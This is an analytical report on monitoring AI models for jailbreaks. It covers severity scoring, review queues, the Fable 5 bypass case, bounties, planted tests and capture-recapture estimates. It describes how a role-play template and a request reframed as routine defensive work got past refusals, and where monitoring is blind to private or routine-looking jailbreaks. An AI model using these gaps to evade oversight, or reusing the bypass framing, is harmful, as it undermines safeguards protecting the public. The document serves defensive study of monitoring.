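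Suppose the innkeeper scene gets a frontier model to answer questions about attacking computers. Reviewers might score it like this on the Forum's scale.

| Criterion | What the reviewers find | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers help a skilled attacker more than public tools do, but less than the unguarded model would | 2 |
| Capability scope | The scene works for finding flaws and, without redesign, for writing malware | 3 |
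| Ease of deployment | A novice can paste it in, but has to carry out the innkeeper's instructions by hand | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Somebody has posted it on a public forum | 3 |

That makes 5 out of 6 for severity and 4 out of 6 for likelihood. Two reviewers could easily disagree about the 2 and the 1. The scores also depend on how the criteria are worded. Under Anthropic's June version, any jailbreak that works on the first or second try gets a high score for ease, and the innkeeper scene might work that quickly.

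### What the scores leave out

Both frameworks measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it means a rating can go out of date. If another company released an open model that answered all the innkeeper's questions, the scene's capability gain would fall to zero. The scene would still get past the filter, though, and the developer's next model might be much more capable. The developer should therefore keep retesting templates that score zero whenever it has a new model. The Forum also stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is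 harmless.

The discovery score is awkward to apply to jailbreaks found in live traffic. If one account is using the innkeeper scene and nobody has published it, the scene may score low for discovery, even though the developer already knows that somebody has found it and this is the best time to fix it. The logs can help with scoring. If they show that the user needed only eleven attempts in one afternoon, the scene was not hard to find.

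Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws a broader criticism from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. The article cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

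A developer searching its own traffic can count the accounts that use a jailbreak template and read what they obtained, which is better evidence than a forecast. It makes sense to order cases by the number of accounts as well as by severity. Anthropic considers actual use in its most severe class, where its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

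Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, that an incident's severity should depend on its consequences and not just on the technique.

Another scoring system, 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives more weight to how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. An AI developer can't read its competitors' logs, but it can try the innkeeper scene on their models. Neither Anthropic's scale nor the Forum's covers weapons or other subjects outside computer security.

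Developers also rate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that they have a reason to understate it, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and he has found that they listen but dispute severity and set repair times on their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's severity scale, but they want every developer to publish its criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include these cases in published statistics.

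Appeals would help with jailbreaks that outsiders report, but when a developer finds a jailbreak in its own logs, nobody outside knows there is a rating to appeal. An auditor could check those ratings in a sample of closed cases, under the same privacy controls as the reviewers.

### How reliable reviewers are

Shen and colleagues found that people agree well on which prompts are jailbreaks. Agreement is lower on finer judgements, such as the harm scores in *Chain of Risk*.

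People rejected some of the labels that Bluesky had given to posts. This result applies only partly to flagged conversations with a model. Whether an answer contains working instructions for an attack is a more factual question than whether a post is rude, but fewer people are qualified to judge it.

The developer can have a second reviewer read the conversations that the first one dismissed. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of real jailbreaks and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless conversations. They would dismiss about 565 of the day's 1,397 conversations, including about 90 jailbreaks. Reading those 565 again would take 28 hours, which would require four more people. It would cut the missed jailbreaks to about nine if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but they may not be, because a conversation convincing enough to fool one reviewer may also fool the other.

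Reviewers may also stop paying close attention. Axelsson worried that people would stop trusting alarms that are often wrong. In the running example, model triage cuts the share of false flags from 91% to 36%, so it may make reviewers more careful as well as save them time. The developer can measure attention directly by adding known jailbreaks to the queue. A reviewer who gets two a day will have read forty after twenty working days, which is enough to detect a serious decline in attention but not a small one.

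Much of the material is unpleasant. Most of the toxic user messages in WildChat were sexual, so a queue that covers every kind of harm would contain a lot of explicit text. Grouping similar conversations spares reviewers some of it, since one person can read a scene once even if it appears in forty conversations. The review tool can also hide each answer until the reviewer asks to see it, and managers can rotate reviewers between subjects. Hiding answers can make the search less thorough, though, because a reviewer who avoids reading an answer may not notice that it was harmful.

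Conversations in a language that few reviewers read form a small queue within the main one. Suppose 2% of the conversations, or 28 a day, are in a language that only one reviewer reads. They take her less than an hour and a half a day, but if she goes away for two weeks, 392 will be waiting when she returns. Colleagues can cover for her using machine translation, though it may remove the odd phrasing that identifies a template. Sangfor found that automated help is also weaker in languages with little training data.

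### From a confirmed jailbreak to a new safeguard

The quickest response to a confirmed jailbreak template is to match its wording. A program can block near-exact copies of the innkeeper scene within hours and search stored conversations for earlier uses. This won't catch a version that replaces the innkeeper with a ship's doctor, so the developer also has to retrain its classifier on many variants of the scene with different requests.

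The developer can use the false positives that reviewers dismissed, such as a real playwright's conversation about an innkeeper character, as harmless examples when training the new classifier. But if a reviewer dismissed a real jailbreak, the classifier will learn to label it harmless, so only dismissals that a second person has checked should go into the training data. The developer should also keep some of the confirmed jailbreak conversations out of training and test the new classifier on them.

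Anthropic's response to the Amazon report is the best-documented example of this process. The government acted on June 12, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained its new classifier. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary measures in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

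A jailbreak template that works on one company's model may work on another's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about such templates. They want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

A new safeguard also adds to the queue if it flags more harmless requests, as Anthropic's does. Suppose an update in the running example raises the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points. The filter then produces about 1,000 more false flags a day, and the reviewer model forwards 50 of them. The ten reviewers can read only three more conversations a day, so the backlog grows by 47 a day. After a month, they get to a new jailbreak about a day later than they would have without the update.

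## What each method finds quickly and what it cannot see

Each method described so far needs a particular kind of evidence, so each misses the jailbreaks that don't produce it. The delays in this table are estimates based on how the methods work, not measurements.

| Method | Evidence needed | Typical delay | Finds quickly | Misses by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt | None | New wordings of known techniques | Techniques unlike its training examples |
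| Answer check | The answer, ideally with its prompt | Seconds if live, hours if offline | Disguised requests with openly harmful answers | Answers that look harmless, and failed attempts |
| Retest | A stored prompt that led to a harmful answer | Hours | Templates that work for many requests | Narrow jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages |
| Matching by wording | Stored text or fingerprints | Hours to a day | Copied templates | Paraphrases and one-off prompts |
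| Grouping by technique | Stored text and a model's description of it | Days | Different wordings of one trick | Tricks the describing model doesn't recognise |
| Usage summaries | A large sample of conversations | Days | Common uses that nobody expected | Rare uses |
| Signals across requests | Requests linked by account, group or time | Hours to weeks | Persistent rewording and sudden spread | Slow attempts and accounts that nothing connects |
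| Random sample | Stored conversations | Days | Frequent failures of the filters | Rare templates |
| Outside reports | Someone willing to tell the developer | Days to months | Jailbreaks that testers look for or people share | Jailbreaks that their users keep private |

Reviewer models and human reviewers aren't in the table because they mostly judge what another method has found. The retest also relies on another method, since it starts from a flagged answer. A jailbreak that gets past the answer check may therefore never reach the retest or the review queue. Adding a method helps most when it starts from different evidence. Random samples and outside reports are slow, but they don't depend on an answer being flagged.

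### Three jailbreaks on one day

Suppose that three new jailbreaks are in use on a day with 10 million conversations:

- The shared template is the innkeeper scene. Somebody has posted it on a forum, and several hundred people use it 600 times in all.
- The private template belongs to one person, who uses it 20 times and shows it to nobody.
- The routine-looking jailbreak also has one user and 20 uses, but its answers look like ordinary software maintenance.

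We assume the input filter flags 14% of each, the rate at which Piet and colleagues' retrained detector caught one kind of automated attack. The other rates come from the earlier examples. The answer check flags 90% of answers that look harmful and 1% of those that look harmless. The reviewer model forwards 90% of the flagged conversations it recognises as jailbreaks and 5% of those it classifies as false flags.

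| Expected on that day | Shared | Private | Routine-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 600 | 20 | 20 |
| Flags from the input filter | 84 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Flagged prompts that reach a person | 76 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| Flags from the answer check | 540 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Uses in a 1% random sample | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the sample holds any | 99.8% | 18% | 18% |

The developer should find the shared template within a day or so. About 76 conversations with nearly the same text reach the reviewers, and a program that matches wording can merge them into one case. A rule that sends any template used by five accounts to review would also find it.

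On average, the filter flags 2.8 of the private template's 20 uses, but it could still miss all 20. The chance of that would be only 5% if the results were independent, but copies of one template tend to get the same result, which makes a complete miss more likely. In the extreme case, where the filter flags either all 20 or none, the chance of a complete miss is 86%.

The answer check does better, with 18 flags, but they are mixed in with about 100,000 false ones. The developer can separate them by first grouping all of the day's prompts by wording, since a group of 20 with 18 flags stands out. This works only if the developer stores the conversations and the user doesn't reword the template much. A rule that requires several accounts would never find this template, because only one person uses it.

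The random sample is less useful than it looks in the table. One percent of the day's traffic is 100,000 conversations, and at three minutes each the developer would need 714 people to read them. A program has to do the reading, and it can make the same mistakes as the other automated checks.

### Why the routine-looking jailbreak may reach no queue

The input filter flags the routine-looking jailbreak as often as the private one, but the reviewer model usually discards the flag because the answer seems to be ordinary maintenance. On about 87% of such days, none of the 20 conversations reaches a person this way.

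The other methods don't help much. The answer check flags these answers no more often than harmless ones, so the group doesn't stand out. The developer has no harmful answer to start a retest from, and a retest would probably produce more answers that look routine. A usage summary would describe a programmer who wanted help with some code. The random sample has an 18% chance of including one of the conversations, but the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

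Even a careful person might not recognise a high-risk answer, because it can look like a benign one. Anthropic counts fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, but finding flaws that other models can't easily find as high-risk.

One possible remedy is to give the same request to a weaker model. If the weaker model finds the same flaw, the answer probably gave the user little that wasn't already available. If only the stronger model finds it, an expert should review the conversation. Doing this for all traffic would be expensive, but a developer could do it for a sample of conversations about code.

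### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it on June 12 because of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The answers it produced looked much like routine work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the evening of June 11 to share a report on the bypass. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

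Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code with known or planted flaws. It refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, but answered when they asked for a kind of help that defenders routinely need. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts.

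The government responded on June 12 with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

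Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic also wrote in its June 12 statement that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

Its critics focused on what the model could do and how the company responded. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon was mainly concerned that people could get the model to write proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Security teams write these too. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

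A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Neither side is a neutral judge of how serious the bypass was, since the officials were defending an unprecedented order and Anthropic was defending its product.

Moussouris disagreed with the government for a different reason. She argued that the requests were legitimate defensive work and that trying to block them would only make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier's extra false flags partly support her argument, though Anthropic did block the reported technique. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other ways of getting the same help.

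### Whether monitoring had noticed the bypass

Anthropic did not say in its June 12 statement or its later account whether monitoring had detected the bypass before Amazon reported it. The press coverage doesn't settle the question either.

A miss could have several innocent explanations. The model had been public for only two days when Amazon called the government, so there was little traffic to search. Amazon's researchers may also have used their own company's cloud, where Anthropic might have had less access to the records. And if the answers were routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, a monitor that didn't flag them was working as intended. But missing them would be a serious failure if Sacks is right, so people would have to agree on how dangerous the answers were before using this case to judge the monitoring.

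Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report from the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Tom's Hardware describes the same report differently, saying the government suspected the group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. This is too uncertain to count as a known case of misuse that monitoring missed.

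Anthropic did search its traffic after a different claim that week, when a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of his examples didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. It also said that a wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

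That review was about Pliny's claim, so it doesn't show whether monitoring had detected Amazon's technique. A search for dangerous content could also miss answers that look routine. Outsiders don't know what share of successful jailbreaks such a review would find, so they can't tell how significant it is that this one found none.

### Bounties, researchers and forums

Outside channels can find jailbreaks that a developer's own monitoring can't, but they depend on what people choose to look for and report.

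An early Anthropic bug bounty programme concentrated on universal jailbreaks, defined as those that get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Participants had little reason to submit a template that worked for only one request. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a later programme, which was open only to invited researchers and ran until May 18, 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. These rules direct effort towards the jailbreaks that would help an attacker most, and away from the narrow ones that monitoring also tends to miss.

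Anthropic invited reports of any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. This should bring in more reports of narrow techniques, but probably also more claims that turn out to be harmless.

Independent researchers choose their own targets, so they may try things that a bounty doesn't reward. But they can take a finding to the press or the government before the developer has assessed it.

Some outsiders specialise in finding old jailbreaks that work on new models. 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model as soon as it comes out, which is how it arrived at its count of 11 for Fable 5. (It attributes the suspension to Pliny's jailbreak, while Anthropic and Axios trace it to Amazon's report.)

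Watching forums is the best way to find templates that people share. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, said people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He said they also advertise on X, which often leads readers to the other sites, though he called this a subjective impression.

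A developer that watches only Telegram may not find a jailbreak until its makers have finished it and begun to sell it. On Discord, it might find the jailbreak while people are still working on it, but many groups there are private. Forum posts also don't show how many people use a jailbreak or what they obtain with it, so the developer has to search its own traffic to find out.

In the three-jailbreak example, forum monitoring would probably find the shared template but would miss the private one, because its owner never posts it. A bounty participant might discover the private technique independently, but developers can't rely on that. Finding the routine-looking jailbreak may depend on an outside expert noticing that the answers are more useful than they seem.

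### Planting test jailbreaks

A developer can measure some of what it misses by planting jailbreaks in its own traffic. Testers write jailbreak templates and use them through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the people who run the monitoring. After a week or a month, the developer counts how many of the templates its methods found. This tests the whole process from the first filter onwards, whereas adding known jailbreaks to the review queue, as suggested earlier, tests only the reviewers.

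Counting templates makes more sense than counting conversations. If testers use one template 600 times and the developer finds it, that is one success, even if 500 of the conversations got no flag. If the testers plant 50 templates and the developer finds 30, the estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. A smaller test would be too imprecise to show whether an update had helped.

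The test can also show where the process fails, because the developer knows which conversations to look for. The fix depends on where the failure occurred. The input filter may never have flagged a template, the reviewer model may have discarded it, a person may have dismissed it, or the system may have deleted the record while it was still in the queue.

The result depends on which jailbreaks the testers plant. If they take all 50 from an old catalogue, the filters may have been trained on most of them, and the recall will look excellent. If every template has 600 uses, the test won't show how well the developer finds private ones. A useful test would include new and old techniques, rare and popular templates, and some answers that look routine.

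Testers who plant jailbreak conversations to test the monitoring can use only techniques they can think of. An attacker's new technique may be harder to find because nobody at the company has imagined it. The testers have to behave like attackers, with realistic retries and gaps between sessions, or the monitoring may detect signs of the test rather than the jailbreak. The developer must also remove the planted conversations from its statistics and keep any harmful answers from leaving the company.

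### Estimating the jailbreaks that nobody found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many jailbreak families no one has found. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch a batch of fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

A developer can treat its traffic monitoring as one catch and outside reports as another. Suppose that over three months it finds 12 new jailbreak families in traffic, while outsiders report 10, and four families are on both lists. Monitoring found four of the 10 reported families, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the families, the 12 on its list imply a total of 30. In general, with $n_1$ families on one list, $n_2$ on the other and $m$ on both, the estimate is

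$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30.$$

The two lists together contain $12 + 10 - 4 = 18$ different families, so about 12 remain unseen.

The numbers are so small that one family can change the estimate a lot. It would rise to 40 if only three families were on both lists, and fall to 24 if five were. The estimate also depends on how the developer defines a family. If the developer counts two versions of the innkeeper scene as separate families, it may fail to match a report with the same technique in traffic, which would make the estimate too high.

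### When the two lists aren't independent

The formula assumes that a family's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it appears on the other. This is probably false for jailbreaks. A popular template leaves many traces in traffic and outsiders are also more likely to notice it, while both channels may miss a private one. The overlap then consists mostly of popular families, and the formula underestimates the total.

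The error can be large. Suppose there are 75 families, 25 popular and 50 private. Monitoring finds 10 of the popular families and two of the private ones. Outsiders report 10 popular families, four of which monitoring also found, and no private ones. The developer again has lists of 12 and 10 with four in common, so it estimates that 12 families remain unseen, when the true number is 57.

A developer can also create dependence between the lists by accident. When a report arrives, the developer's staff search the traffic for the same template and may add it to the monitoring list. Suppose two of the four shared families got onto that list this way. Without them, monitoring found only 10 families, two of which were also on the outside list, and the estimate becomes $10 \times 10 / 2 = 50$ instead of 30. The developer should therefore record the date and source of each discovery, and count a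 family as found by monitoring only if monitoring found it before anyone reported it.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high, by making the lists overlap less than chance would predict. If a developer blocks each template as soon as it is reported, monitoring is less likely to find that template in later traffic. Overlap also falls if bounty participants look mainly for biological jailbreaks while monitoring mainly targets cyberattacks. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

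The developer can reduce these errors by making separate estimates for shared and private templates, or for different subjects, though the small numbers make this difficult. A third list, such as templates from forums, would also help it check whether two channels find the same families unusually often. But however many lists the developer uses, the estimate will leave out any jailbreak that none of the channels could find, such as the routine-looking one if it escapes monitoring and nobody outside thinks to test for it.

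Planted tests and capture-recapture work well together because a planted test can show that monitoring misses a routine-looking jailbreak, while capture-recapture can include techniques that the developer's own testers didn't invent.

It is unclear whether any AI developer has published a miss rate from planted tests or an estimate of how many jailbreak families it hasn't found. Anthropic runs its monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic, which is close to a planted test, but bounty participants have no reason to hide what they're doing. The company's account of the Fable 5 episode gives the share of attempts using one known technique that the new classifier blocks, but not the share of unknown techniques that its monitoring finds. Developers could publish the size of each list and how much the lists overlap without revealing any templates.
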